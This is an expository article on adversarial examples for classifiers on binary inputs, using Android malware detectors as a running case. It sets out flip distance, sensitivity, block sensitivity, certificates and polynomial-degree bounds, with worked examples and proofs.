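# Adversarial Examples for Classifiers on Binary Inputs: How Many Bit Changes Flip the Output

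## What is an adversarial example when the input is a string of bits?

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into classes. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make the classifier get it wrong. The term dates from 2013, when Christian Szegedy and colleagues found pairs of images that looked the same to a person but a neural network put into different classes. The practice is older than the term. As Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro recount in *More Is Never Less* (2026), researchers showed more than twenty years ago that adding a few words typical of legitimate mail could get spam past a filter.

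A simple spam filter can take as input a list of yes/no facts about whether particular words occur in a message. With 1 for yes and 0 for no, the message becomes a string of n bits. A classifier that answers yes or no to such a string is a Boolean function, a rule f that assigns 0 or 1 to each of the 2ⁿ possible strings. The natural measure of a change to the input is the number of bits that changed, whereas for images people disagree about how to measure a "slight" alteration.

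### An app as a list of bits

Android malware detection works this way today. DREBIN, a method from 2014, inspects an app without running it and records which items from a long list the app contains, such as a requested permission, a call to a particular system function or a network address. The list used for a 2025 competition had 1,461,078 items, according to *DeepTrust* (Pulido-Cortázar, Gibert and Manyà, 2025). The DREBIN classifier gives each item a weight, adds up the weights of the items present and outputs 1, for malicious, when the total exceeds a cut-off. A rule of this form is called a threshold classifier.

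The organisers tested the entries on 1,250 malicious apps and let a simulated attacker change at most 25 bits in each app's string. DREBIN caught 77.3% of the apps without the attack and 0.5% under it, which is 6 apps instead of 966. The winning entry, a sequence of neural networks trained on altered examples, fell from 78.3% to 43.3%. These figures give only a lower bound on the classifiers' fragility. Each missed app shows that 25 or fewer changes were enough to evade detection, but the attack may have missed changes that would have worked on apps the winner still caught.

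The attacker must also turn the altered string into a working app. Deleting a permission that the malicious code needs breaks the app, so most studies allow the attacker only to add features, which turns 0s into 1s. Herzog and colleagues therefore treat attacks on the bit string as a theoretical upper bound on what an attacker can achieve. Additions alone cannot help a malicious app evade a detector whose score never falls when features are added. The counts defined next ignore such restrictions and let any bit flip in either direction, so a real attacker needs at least as many changes as they indicate.

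### Counting flips

The Hamming distance between two strings of equal length is the number of positions in which they differ. For example, the distance between 11111 and 11100 is 2. The flip distance r(x) of an input x is the smallest Hamming distance from x to any string on which the classifier f gives the other answer. If f gives the same answer on every input, r(x) is infinite. The sensitivity s(f,x) is the number of bits of x that change the output when flipped alone. The idea of sensitivity goes back to work that called it critical complexity, according to the standard survey by Buhrman and de Wolf (2002), *Complexity Measures and Decision Tree Complexity*.

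Flip distance, r(x), is the smallest number of bit changes that flips the output, while sensitivity, s(f,x), counts the single-bit changes that flip it. The flip distance is therefore 1 whenever the sensitivity is at least 1. If the sensitivity is 0, the flip distance is at least 2, but its exact value can't be determined from the sensitivity alone. Block sensitivity and certificate complexity also account for bits that matter only in groups.

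We use four functions as running examples. AND outputs 1 only if every bit is 1. Parity outputs 1 if the number of 1s is odd. Majority outputs 1 if more than half of the bits are 1. A dictator outputs the value of one fixed bit, here the first. They behave as follows on two five-bit inputs.

| Function | Output at 11111 | s | r | Output at 11100 | s | r |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 1 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
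| Parity | 1 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| Majority | 1 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Dictator | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

At 11111, flipping any single bit changes the output of AND, while changing the output of majority takes three flips. At 11100, majority is easier to change than AND. It outputs 1 because three of the five bits are 1, so flipping any one of those three changes the output, though flipping a 0 does not. AND outputs 0 there, and an attacker has to flip both 0s to change that.

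Flipping any bit of any string changes parity's output, because the count of 1s goes from odd to even or back. The dictator also has flip distance 1 everywhere, but its sensitivity is 1 compared with parity's 5, because an attacker can change its output only by flipping the first bit. A single flip can change majority's output only when the vote is close. Kövér, Butoi and colleagues show in *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* (2026) that for majority on an odd number n = 2m + 1 of bits, only strings with m or m + 1 ones have nonzero sensitivity, and each of those has sensitivity m + 1.

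### The worst input, a random input and a real one

The number of bit flips needed to change the output depends on the input. One can use the worst input, and s(f), written without an x, is the largest sensitivity of f at any input. By this measure, AND on five bits is as sensitive as parity, since both have s(f) = 5.

When the input is instead drawn at random, with all 32 strings equally likely, AND drops from joint first place in sensitivity to last. Its sensitivity is 5 at 11111, 1 at the five strings with a single 0, and zero everywhere else, so its average is 10/32, or about 0.3. The average is still 5 for parity, 1.9 for majority and 1 for the dictator. For AND, the gap between the worst case and the average widens with length. On 100 bits, one flip still changes the output at the all-ones string, but a random string has about 50 zeros and an attacker must flip every one of them. *Adversarial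 Risk and Robustness* (Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, 2018) gives the mean flip distance of AND on n bits as n/2 + 2⁻ⁿ, where the 2⁻ⁿ is a correction for the all-ones string. Majority also becomes harder to flip at random inputs as length grows, but more slowly. One flip is enough at 20 of the 32 strings of five bits, about 16% of strings of 101 bits and about 5% of strings of 1,001 bits.

Real inputs can look very different from random strings. An earlier version of the Android data had 545,333 features, and a random string of that length would contain about 272,700 ones, give or take a few hundred. Grosse, Papernot and colleagues found in *Adversarial Perturbations Against Deep Neural Networks for Malware Classification* (2016) that the average app had 48 ones, the average malicious app had 62, and the largest app in the collection had 9,661. So even a rigorous statement about random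 strings does not apply to apps without further argument.

Images show a similar mismatch. In *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) shrank high-resolution pictures to several sizes and measured how much of the space of possible images each class occupies. The share fell exponentially as the resolution rose, which contradicts the common theoretical assumption that a class spreads out over the space. Even so, adversarial examples became easier to construct at higher resolution, for reasons the theory's assumptions do not cover.

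### What counts as a successful attack

So far, an attack has counted as successful if it changes the output, even if the original output was wrong or the new one is right. Diochnos and colleagues sorted the definitions in use by what f(x′) is compared with. Here x′ is the altered input, and c(x) is the true label of x.

| Definition | The attack succeeds if | What one must know to check it |
|---|---|---|
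| Prediction change | f(x′) ≠ f(x) | the classifier |
| Corrupted instance, or "constant in the ball" | f(x′) ≠ c(x) | the classifier and the true label of the original |
| Error region, or "exact in the ball" | f(x′) ≠ c(x′) | the classifier and the true label of the altered input |

The "ball" in the alternative names is the set of all strings within the permitted number of flips of x.

If the classifier is right about x and the alteration does not change the true label, then f(x), c(x) and c(x′) are the same bit and the definitions agree. This is usually true of an accurate image classifier and an invisible change. It is also true of a correctly detected malicious app that stays malicious after the change. On short bit strings, though, a single flip can easily change the true label.

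Suppose an app is malicious exactly when it reads text messages (bit 1) and sends data to an unknown server (bit 2), but a classifier has learned to flag an app only if it does both and also requests administrator rights (bit 3). The classifier's output differs from the true label only on the string 110, because the classifier computes the AND of all three bits when the true label is the AND of the first two.

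| Change | f before and after | c before and after | Prediction change | Corrupted instance | Error region |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 111 → 110 | 1, 0 | 1, 1 | success | success | success |
| 111 → 011 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | success | success | failure |
| 010 → 110 | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | failure | failure | success |
| 110 → 111 | 0, 1 | 1, 1 | success | failure | failure |

Dropping the administrator request (111 → 110) is an evasion under every definition. If the app instead stops reading messages (111 → 011), it becomes harmless and the classifier correctly clears it, but this still counts as a successful attack under two of the definitions. Changing 010 to 110 makes a harmless app malicious without changing the classifier's output, which counts as a failure only under the error-region definition. In the last row, the change turns a wrong answer into a right one, which still counts as a successful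 attack under prediction change.

The two definitions disagree most when the true label is the string's parity. Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues point out in *On the Hardness of Robust Classification* (2021) that, with a budget of one flip, a classifier that computes parity perfectly is open to attack at every input under the corrupted-instance definition and at none under the error-region definition. A classifier that always outputs 0 does better under the corrupted-instance definition, because no flip can change its output and it errs only on the half of the strings whose parity is 1. A learner trained to minimise corrupted-instance errors would therefore choose the constant classifier over the perfect one. Under the error-region definition, the constant classifier fails at every input, since every string either has parity 1 or is one flip away from a string that does.

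The choice of definition can also change a classifier's measured robustness by a factor of five. Diochnos and colleagues had a standard algorithm learn ANDs of some subset of 100 bits from random examples. When the true rule involved 20 bits or more, the training sample almost never contained an input with label 1, so the algorithm kept its starting guess, the AND of all 100 bits. Changing that classifier's output on a random string requires flipping every 0, which is about 50 bits. If the true rule involves 20 bits, about 10 flips are enough to make the classifier wrong, because setting those 20 bits to 1 changes the true label to 1 while the classifier still outputs 0.

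Diochnos and colleagues conclude that the error-region definition should be the default. The case for it is strong on bit strings because it is the only one of the three that guarantees that a successful attack produces a mistake. However, nobody usually knows the true label of an altered input outside the training data, which is why Liu (2026), in *Fundamental questions on robustness and accuracy for classical and quantum learning algorithms*, prefers to work with the other two. *When are Local Queries Useful for Robust Learning?* (2022) leaves the choice to the problem at hand and suggests the corrupted-instance definition where a wide margin separates the classes. Some papers, such as *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (2025), go further and rule out by definition any change that alters the true label. Under that rule, only 111 → 110 in the table above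 would still count as an attack.

Flip distance and sensitivity belong to the prediction-change family. They depend only on the function f, not on the correct labels, so they can be analyzed exactly. A large r(x) means that the answer at x is stable, but the answer may still be wrong.

### A classifier as a polynomial

Every Boolean classifier on n bits can be written as a table of 2ⁿ outputs or as a polynomial in its input bits. For AND on two bits, the polynomial is x₁x₂, which equals 1 when both bits are 1 and 0 otherwise. For XOR, which is parity on two bits, it is x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂. At the inputs 00, 01, 10 and 11, this equals 0, 1, 1 and 1 + 1 − 2 = 0.

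No variable ever needs an exponent, because 0² = 0 and 1² = 1, so x² can always give way to x. A polynomial without exponents is called multilinear, and each Boolean function has exactly one that matches it on all bit strings. Cai and Langley (2020), in *Boolean Function Complexity Measures*, build it one bit at a time. Let Q be the polynomial for f when the last bit is 0, and R the polynomial for f when the last bit is 1. Then

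f = xₙR + (1 − xₙ)Q.

For XOR, Q is x₁ and R is 1 − x₁. Multiplying out x₂(1 − x₁) + (1 − x₂)x₁ gives the formula above.

The terms that contain xₙ add up to xₙ(R − Q), where R − Q is the change in the output when the last bit goes from 0 to 1. The same works for any other bit. In AND, x₁ is multiplied by x₂, so flipping the first bit changes the output only when the second is 1. In XOR, x₁ is multiplied by 1 − 2x₂, which is always 1 or −1, so flipping the first bit always changes the output. Majority on three bits has the polynomial x₁x₂ + x₁x₃ + x₂x₃ − 2x₁x₂x₃, in which x₁ is multiplied by x₂ + x₃ − 2x₂x₃. This is the XOR of the other two bits, so flipping the first bit changes the output exactly when the other two differ. The degree of f, written deg(f), is the number of variables in the longest term of its polynomial. It is 1 for a dictator, 2 for AND and XOR on two bits, and 3 for majority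 on three bits.

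## How few flips are enough at a given input?

Some bits change the output only when flipped together, as the two 0s in 11100 do for AND. A set of bits is a sensitive block at x if flipping all of them changes the output, and it is minimal if flipping only some of them never does. AND has only one sensitive block at 11100, the set {4, 5}. For majority at 11111, any three, four or five bits form a sensitive block, but only the ten triples are minimal.

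The flip distance r(x) is the size of the smallest sensitive block at x. If f is not constant, every input x has a sensitive block, because the positions where x differs from any string with the other answer form one. The bounds on r(x) below hold for every non-constant f.

### The price of a robust input

Let B be a minimal sensitive block at x, and let y be the string that results from flipping B. The output at y differs from the output at x. Now flip one bit of B back. The result is x with only part of B flipped, and since B is minimal, the output there is f(x) again. Every bit of B is therefore sensitive at y, so y has at least as many sensitive bits as B has members. Taking B to be the smallest block gives

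r(x) ≤ s(f).

If changing the output at x takes many flips, there is another input where one flip is enough. For majority on 101 bits, changing the output at the all-ones string takes 51 flips. The result is a string with 50 ones and 51 zeros, where flipping any one of the zeros changes the output back. For AND on 100 bits, changing the output at a typical string takes about 50 flips and leads to the all-ones string, where flipping any one of the 100 bits changes the output back.

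The bound means that keeping a classifier's sensitivity low also limits its robustness. If no input has more than five sensitive bits, then every input, however long, is within five flips of one with the other output. But a small flip distance does not imply low sensitivity, since parity on n bits has sensitivity n and flip distance 1 at every input.

Because y always has the opposite output to x, r(x) is at most the largest sensitivity among inputs with that opposite output. For AND, strings with output 0 have at most one sensitive bit, so one flip is enough to change the output at the all-ones string, whereas the bound s(f) = n shows only that n flips are enough.

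Block sensitivity leads to another bound. At an input x, bs(f,x) is the largest number of sensitive blocks that do not overlap, and bs(f) is the largest value over all inputs. A sensitive bit is a block of size one, so s(f,x) ≤ bs(f,x). Each block in such a collection has at least r(x) bits, and the blocks share none of the n bits, so

r(x) · bs(f,x) ≤ n.

If 20 attacks on a 100-bit input each change the classifier's output and no two of them flip the same bit, at least one attack flips five bits or fewer. For the majority function on 101 bits, any two attacks on the all-ones input must share a bit, because each has to flip at least 51 bits.

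Noam Nisan introduced block sensitivity to study parallel computers. Its logarithm determines, up to a constant factor, how long an idealised parallel machine needs to compute f. Chakraborty and Gál (2026), in *Nearly Tight Bounds on the Block Number of Boolean Functions*, give an equivalent definition that suits security. Suppose several parties each control a separate part of the input and can set their own bits as they like. Then bs(f,x) is the largest number of parties who could each change the output at x alone.

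### Certificates

A certificate for x is a set of bits such that every string that agrees with x on those bits has output f(x). The size of the smallest certificate at x is C(f,x), and C(f) is the largest of these sizes over all inputs. For AND on five bits, the smallest certificate at 11100 has size 1, since a single 0 makes the output 0, while the one at 11111 has size 5, since the output is 1 only when every bit is 1.

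| Function | Input | r | s | bs | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 11111 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| AND | 11100 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Parity | either | 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Majority | 11111 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Majority | 11100 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Dictator | either | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If f(z) ≠ f(x), an attacker can change the output at x by copying the bits of z's smallest certificate into x, which flips at most C(f,z) bits. The altered x contains a certificate for the opposite answer, so its output must change. Therefore r(x) is at most the size of the smallest certificate for the opposite answer.

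In the malware classifier that computes the AND of three features, one missing feature is enough to certify "harmless", so one flip always clears a flagged app. Certifying "malicious" takes all three bits, and an app with none of the features needs three flips to be flagged.

Decision trees show how strong this bound can be. A decision tree reads one bit at a time, using the values it has read so far to choose the next bit. The bits it reads before answering form a certificate for that answer. If a tree never reads more than ten bits and gives each of the two answers on some input, then every input is within ten flips of the other answer, even if the input has over a million bits, as in the Android competition.

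Copying a certificate can also reveal attacks that the sensitivity bound misses. Let f output 1 if the first of 100 bits is 1, or if the other 99 are all 1. Its sensitivity is 99, at the input with a 0 followed by 99 ones. But a 1 in the first bit is a certificate for output 1, so flipping that bit is enough at every input with output 0.

A certificate at an input must contain at least one bit of every sensitive block at that input. Otherwise, flipping the block would change the output while leaving the certificate intact, which is impossible. Blocks that do not overlap each need a separate bit, so C(f,x) ≥ bs(f,x). *Tools and Sensitivity* (2019) also shows this in one line.

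There is a bound in the other direction too. Collect minimal sensitive blocks at x that do not overlap, one after another, until no further one fits. The collection has at most bs(f,x) blocks, each with at most s(f) bits, and together they form a certificate. Suppose they did not. Some string would then agree with x on all of these bits and still get the other answer. The positions where it differs from x would form a sensitive block outside the collection, and that block would contain a minimal one that still fitted. This contradicts the way the collection came about, so

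bs(f) ≤ C(f) ≤ bs(f) · s(f).

For majority on five bits at the input 11111, bs is 1, s(f) is 3 and the smallest certificate has 3 bits, so the certificate size equals the upper bound. For AND at the same input, the certificate size equals the lower bound.

### Explanations and attacks

Researchers who explain the outputs of machine-learning models also use certificates and sensitive blocks, but under other names. An abductive explanation of why a model gave its output is a certificate that contains no smaller certificate. A contrastive explanation is a set of features that can change the output when no proper subset of them can, which for binary inputs is a minimal sensitive block.

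A set of bits is a certificate exactly when it touches every sensitive block. Likewise, a set contains a sensitive block exactly when it touches every certificate, because if it contains no sensitive block, the remaining bits settle the output and form a certificate that the set does not touch. The minimal certificates are therefore the minimal sets that touch every minimal sensitive block, and vice versa, so each list determines the other. *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations* (2020) established this "hitting-set duality" for machine-learning models. According to Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, it builds on Reiter's work in the 1980s on finding faulty components in a system.

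AND at 11100 has one minimal block, {4, 5}, and two minimal certificates, {4} and {5}. An example in *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) has the reverse pattern, with one explanation, {2, 3}, and two contrastive sets, {2} and {3}. For majority at 11111, the ten triples are both the minimal attacks and the minimal certificates, which is possible because any two triples among five bits overlap. *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022) notes that a feature occurs in some abductive explanation exactly when it occurs in some contrastive one, so a complete list of explanations includes every bit that appears in a minimal attack.

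A single contrastive explanation can still be much larger than r(x). Létoffé and colleagues point out that these explanations are adversarial examples under Hamming distance, but they are minimal only in the sense that no proper subset of the flips is enough, so a different set may be smaller. For the 100-bit function above, the minimal blocks at the all-zeros string are {1} and {2, …, 100}. A tool that returned the larger block would report an attack of 99 flips where one is enough.

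*Efficient Contrastive Explanations on Demand* (2024) restricts both kinds of explanation to changes within a given distance of the input, and the duality still holds, so each list determines the other. If r(x) exceeds that distance, no allowed change flips the output, and the empty set is a sufficient explanation.

Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2019), in *On Relating Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, had earlier proved a version for the classifier as a whole. They define an explanation, independently of any particular input, as a minimal set of feature values that forces a given answer, and a counterexample as a minimal set that forces a different answer. Every explanation must differ from every counterexample in the value of at least one feature, since otherwise some input would match both and need two outputs. In one of their examples, a set of rules predicts whether a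 customer will wait for a restaurant table. "Some patrons are present and the estimated wait is not over 60 minutes" forces a yes, while "the wait is over 60 minutes" forces a no.

They also used this to turn the copying argument into an exact formula for r(x). Copying a counterexample into x flips only the positions where the two disagree. The smallest number of these flips over all counterexamples equals r(x), because the nearest string with another answer must contain a counterexample.

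To illustrate the duality, Ignatiev and colleagues trained neural networks to tell handwritten 5s from 6s in images with only black and white pixels. In one image of a 5, they let a patch of 20 pixels vary and held the others fixed. They found 20 explanations, each a single black pixel, and one counterexample, in which all 20 pixels are white. Any black pixel in the patch is enough to keep the answer "5", so an attacker confined to the patch has to make all 20 white. An image of a 6 with a patch of seven pixels gave the same result with the colours exchanged. An attacker free to alter the whole image might need fewer changes.

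### Eighteen attacks that single flips miss

A common way to probe a classifier is to flip each bit of an input in turn and see whether the output changes. A function David Rubinstein devised in 1995 shows how much this test can miss. In the version that *Tools and Sensitivity* describes, the 36 input bits are split into six groups of six, each made up of three adjacent pairs. The function outputs 1 if at least one group has one pair equal to 11 and its other four bits equal to 0.

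At the all-zeros string no group fires, and all 36 single flips leave the output at 0. But flipping both bits of any of the function's 18 pairs makes that pair's group fire. These pairs share no bits, so the input has sensitivity 0 and block sensitivity 18. A tester would have to try pairs to find these attacks, and 18 of the 630 possible pairs work. The bound r(x) · bs(f,x) ≤ n holds with equality here, since 2 · 18 = 36.

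The sensitivity of the whole function is only 6. The three patterns that make a group fire are 110000, 001100 and 000011, and any two of them differ in four positions. A group that is not firing can therefore be one flip away from at most one of them, so it has at most one sensitive bit. With six groups, an input with output 0 has at most six sensitive bits, and it has exactly six if every group is 100000. If the output is 1 and two or more groups fire, no single flip changes the output. If only one group fires, the sensitive bits are exactly the six bits in that group.

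No input has more than 18 disjoint blocks that each flip the output. When the output is 0, a minimal attack makes one group fire, and three patterns make each group fire. When the output is 1, every attack must alter a firing group, which has six bits, so at most six attacks can be disjoint. So s(f) = 6 and bs(f) = 18. The same construction on n = s² bits has sensitivity s and block sensitivity s²/2. A theorem Hao Huang proved in 2019 implies that block sensitivity is at most a fixed power of sensitivity.

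The all-zeros string also needs a large certificate. It must include a bit from each of the 18 pairs, and the first bit of each pair is enough, since fixing it at 0 prevents the pair from becoming 11. The six bits of a single firing group are enough to certify the answer 1.

The function is most robust at inputs where all six groups fire. An attacker has to stop every group, which takes one flip in each, so r(x) = 6 and the bound r(x) ≤ s(f) holds with equality. After those six flips, each group is one flip away from firing again.

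### How many small attacks can there be?

At the input where all six groups fire, the attacker can choose any of six bits in each group. That makes 6⁶ = 46,656 minimal attacks of six bits. At most six of them are disjoint, so block sensitivity gives no hint of their number. Chakraborty and Gál bounded this count, with overlaps allowed. For any Boolean function and any input, the number of minimal sensitive blocks with at most k bits is at most

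(6s(f))ᵏ.

This bound does not depend on the input length n, so if a function has low sensitivity and a long input, very few of the possible small changes can be minimal attacks. For example, the addressing function on 1,034 bits reads its first ten bits as a number from 0 to 1,023 and outputs the bit stored at that position among the other 1,024. Its sensitivity is 11, so no input has more than 66² = 4,356 minimal attacks of one or two bits, out of 534,061 possible pairs and 1,034 single bits. The actual number can be much lower. Suppose the selected bit is 0, the ten stored bits that could be selected by flipping one address bit are also 0, and the remaining stored bits are 1. The attacker can flip the selected bit, flip an address bit and the stored bit that it then selects (10 ways), or flip two address bits (45 ways), for a total of 56 minimal attacks.

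Counting only minimal blocks excludes attacks with unnecessary flips. For example, a dictator function on n bits, whose output depends only on the first bit, has n − 1 sensitive pairs, because flipping the first bit together with any other bit changes the output. The second flip in each pair is unnecessary. Every sensitive block of at most k bits contains a minimal one, so the theorem limits the number of different small attacks that remain after unnecessary flips are removed.

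The proof counts a slightly wider class of sets, which Chakraborty and Gál call bricks. A set B is a brick at x if each bit of B is sensitive at the input obtained by flipping all of B in x. The argument for r(x) ≤ s(f) showed that every minimal sensitive block is a brick, so an upper bound on the number of bricks also bounds the number of minimal sensitive blocks.

1. Consider only bricks of at most k bits. Give each brick of exactly k bits weight 1 and each smaller brick weight 3s, where s is the sensitivity of f. Choose the input x at which the total weight is largest.
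2. Move from x to each of its n neighbours, which differ from x in one bit j. If a brick of two or more bits contains j, removing j from it leaves a brick at the neighbour. A brick of k bits shrinks to k − 1 bits in this way for k different choices of j, and each time its weight rises from 1 to 3s.
3. If a brick of i bits does not contain j, it usually remains a brick at the neighbour. It can fail only if j is sensitive at the string with the whole brick flipped, or at one of the i strings with all but one of its bits flipped. Each of these i + 1 strings has at most s sensitive bits, so at most s(i + 1) neighbours spoil the brick.
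4. No neighbour has more total weight than x, so over all neighbours together the gains cannot exceed the losses. But each brick of k bits gains more than it loses when s and k are at least 2. The smaller bricks must make up the difference, which is possible only if there are enough of them. Working out the numbers shows that the total weight at x is at most 6s times the number of bricks with fewer than k bits.

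Raising the permitted size by one thus multiplies the largest possible number of bricks by at most 6s. There are at most s bricks of a single bit, and repeating the step gives (6s)ᵏ. (A function with s = 1 depends on one bit only and has a single brick.)

Kenyon and Kutin used a similar weighting in 2004 to bound the number of disjoint blocks. Their method does not directly extend to overlapping minimal blocks, because a block can stop being minimal at a neighbouring input in too many ways. Bricks avoid this problem, but they can far outnumber the minimal sensitive blocks. For example, parity on n bits has only n minimal sensitive blocks at each input, all single bits, but all 2ⁿ − 1 non-empty sets of bits are bricks.

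For fixed k, the bound is optimal up to a constant factor. Chakraborty and Gál show this with a function that splits n bits into √n groups of √n bits and outputs 1 if every group contains a 1. Its sensitivity s is √n. If k groups are all zeros and every other group contains a 1, the attacker must put a 1 into each all-zero group. There are s ways to do this in each group, so there are sᵏ minimal attacks. The theorem gives no information about highly sensitive functions. For example, majority on 101 bits has sensitivity 51, so the bound for k = 2 is 306² = 93,636, but there are only 5,151 sets of one or two bits.

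### Giving overlapping blocks fractional weights

Block sensitivity takes each block whole or leaves it out. Fractional block sensitivity, written fbs(f,x), lets blocks overlap if they share the bits between them. It is the solution of a linear program, a problem of maximising a sum under linear constraints. Give every sensitive block B at x a weight w(B) ≥ 0, and

- maximise the sum of w(B) over all sensitive blocks B,
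- subject to the condition that, for each bit, the weights of the blocks containing it add up to at most 1.

If every weight must be 0 or 1, the blocks with weight 1 cannot overlap, and the largest total weight is bs(f,x). For majority at 11111, this is 1. If fractional weights are allowed, each of the ten triples can have weight 1/6, because each bit lies in six of them, and the total is 10/6 = 5/3. This is the maximum, because adding up the conditions for all n bits counts each block's weight at least r(x) times, so r(x) · fbs(f,x) ≤ n. Here r(x) = 3 and n = 5, so fbs(f,x) is at most 5/3.

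The fractional version of a certificate gives each bit a non-negative weight so that every sensitive block has a total weight of at least 1, and minimizes the sum of the weights over all bits. For majority at 11111, a weight of 1/3 on each bit again achieves 5/3. Kayal, Laplante and colleagues (2026) explain in *Certification complexity of Boolean functions* that the two linear programs are duals of each other, so they always have the same value. An ordinary certificate is the special case where every weight is 0 or 1, so bs(f,x) ≤ fbs(f,x) ≤ C(f,x).

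Fractional block sensitivity also measures how likely random errors can be to change the output when errors in different bits may depend on one another. Suppose an attacker picks a block of bits to flip at random, but no bit may flip with probability above ε. If ε · fbs(f,x) is at most 1, the attacker can change the output with that probability by choosing each block B with probability ε · w(B), and no other strategy does better.

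*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) uses fractional block sensitivity in a method for training AI systems on questions too hard for people to judge directly. One model, the prover, breaks a claim into q subclaims, and another, the estimator, assigns probabilities to them. A fixed rule computes the answer to the claim from the answers to the subclaims, so it is a Boolean function of q bits. The rule is ρ-stable if errors of probability at most ε in each subclaim change the overall answer with probability at most ρε, which holds exactly when its fractional block sensitivity at the true answers is at most ρ. For example, if two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, the majority verdict has ρ = 4, because an adversary must reverse a quarter of the favourable studies to overturn it. A proof with 100 indispensable steps has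 ρ = 100. With d levels of subclaims, an honest prover who can answer every subclaim and whose arguments are stable can secure an expected reward of at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹, so the guaranteed reward is small for fragile arguments, even correct ones. The guarantee against a dishonest prover does not need stability. An earlier preprint defined stability through conditional probabilities, which led to an error in its main theorem. The corrected definition instead limits the overall probability of error in each subclaim.

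## Why must a complicated function be fragile somewhere?

For every input, changing some set of at most s(f) bits flips the output, and some input has s(f) bits that each flip the output alone. The lowest possible sensitivity depends on how complicated the function is, measured here by its degree, the number of variables in the longest term of its polynomial.

Degree describes a function as a whole, not its behaviour at one input. Suppose a decision tree computes f and never reads more than k bits. Each path that ends in the answer 1 corresponds to a product of at most k factors, xⱼ for a bit that must be 1 and 1 − xⱼ for a bit that must be 0. The sum of these products equals f on every string, so deg(f) ≤ k. Nisan and Szegedy (1994), in *On the Degree of Boolean Functions as Real Polynomials*, proved that a function of degree d depends on at most d · 2ᵈ bits, so a function of low degree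 does not depend on most of a long input. A classifier that depends on all 1,461,078 features of the Android competition therefore has degree at least 17.

### Flip distance and degree

Take an input x with flip distance r and a sensitive block B of r bits. Hold all other bits at their values in x, and let yᵢ be 1 if the i-th bit of B has flipped and 0 if not. No smaller set of flips changes the output, so it stays at f(x) until all the yᵢ are 1. As a function of y, the classifier is now the AND of r bits, or 1 minus that AND if f(x) = 1. The polynomial of this AND is y₁y₂…yᵣ, which has degree r. To get it from the polynomial of f, one replaces each variable by a constant, by yᵢ or by 1 − yᵢ, and none of these substitutions can raise the degree. Hence

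r(x) ≤ deg(f).

AND on n bits meets this bound at the all-zeros string, where an attacker has to flip all n bits. The earlier bound, r(x) ≤ s(f), is weaker for the three-bit function that outputs 1 unless all its bits are equal, which has degree 2 and sensitivity 3. It is stronger for a four-bit function discussed below, which has degree 4 and sensitivity 2.

### Many separate attacks require a high degree

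Nisan and Szegedy also proved that block sensitivity is at most 2 · deg(f)². Their proof uses the fact that a low-degree polynomial cannot rise quickly from 0 to 1 and then stay between those values for long.

1. Choose an input x with t = bs(f) sensitive blocks that do not overlap. Assume f(x) = 0 (if not, use 1 − f). Let g(y₁, …, yₜ) be the output of f after flipping every block i with yᵢ = 1. Then g is 0 at the all-zeros string and 1 at every string with a single 1. As before, the substitution does not raise the degree.
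2. Average the polynomial of g over all orderings of its t variables. On a string with k ones, the average of a product of j variables is k(k − 1)…(k − j + 1) divided by t(t − 1)…(t − j + 1). This is a polynomial of degree j in k. The whole average is therefore a polynomial p(k) in one variable, of some degree d ≤ deg(f). It has p(0) = 0 and p(1) = 1, and it lies between 0 and 1 at every whole number from 0 to t, because there it is an average of outputs of g.
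3. Since p rises by 1 between k = 0 and k = 1, its slope is at least 1 somewhere in between. Markov's inequality limits such slopes. If a polynomial of degree d stays within a band of height h on an interval of length t, its slope on that interval is at most d²h/t.
4. Between whole numbers, p may leave the band from 0 to 1, but not by much. Let c be its steepest slope on the interval from 0 to t. Every point is within 1/2 of a whole number, so p goes at most c/2 above 1 or below 0, and the band has height at most 1 + c. Markov's inequality gives c ≤ d²(1 + c)/t, or t ≤ d²(1 + 1/c). Since c is at least 1, t is at most 2d².

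For OR on two bits, whose polynomial is y₁ + y₂ − y₁y₂, the average in step 2 is p(k) = k − k(k − 1)/2. Its values at k = 0, 1 and 2 are 0, 1 and 1, which match the outputs of OR when k of its bits are 1.

Avishay Tal later removed the factor 2. One way to do so is to feed t copies of g, each with its own inputs, into another copy of g. The new function has t² bits and degree at most d², and every single flip at the all-zeros string still changes its output. The bound now gives t² ≤ 2d⁴, so t ≤ √2 · d². With more layers the constant comes as close to 1 as one likes, so

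bs(f) ≤ deg(f)².

*Relationships between the number of inputs and other complexity measures* (2020) lowers the constant below 1 by adding random noise to the input instead of averaging over orderings. The resulting polynomial stays bounded on the whole interval, which avoids the loss in step 4. The right exponent is still unknown, and Epoch AI's *Sensitivity versus Degree for Boolean Multilinear Polynomials* lists finding functions whose sensitivity exceeds deg(f)^1.63 as an open problem.

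### Polynomials that are only approximately right

The approximate degree of f, written adeg(f), is the lowest degree of a real polynomial that is within 1/3 of f on every bit string. The 1/3 is arbitrary, and Paturi (1992) notes that any constant below 1/2 would work.

Approximation can save a great deal. AND on n bits has degree n, but Nisan and Szegedy's construction approximates it with a polynomial of degree about 2√n. They use the Chebyshev polynomials Tₖ, which stay between −1 and 1 on the interval from −1 to 1 and then rise with a slope of at least k². If z is the number of ones in the string, the polynomial

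Tₖ(z/(n − 1)) / Tₖ(n/(n − 1))

equals 1 when z = n. For every smaller z the numerator lies between −1 and 1, while the denominator is at least 1 + k²/(n − 1). On 100 bits, k = 20 makes the denominator larger than 5, so a polynomial of degree 20 stays within 0.2 of a function of degree 100.

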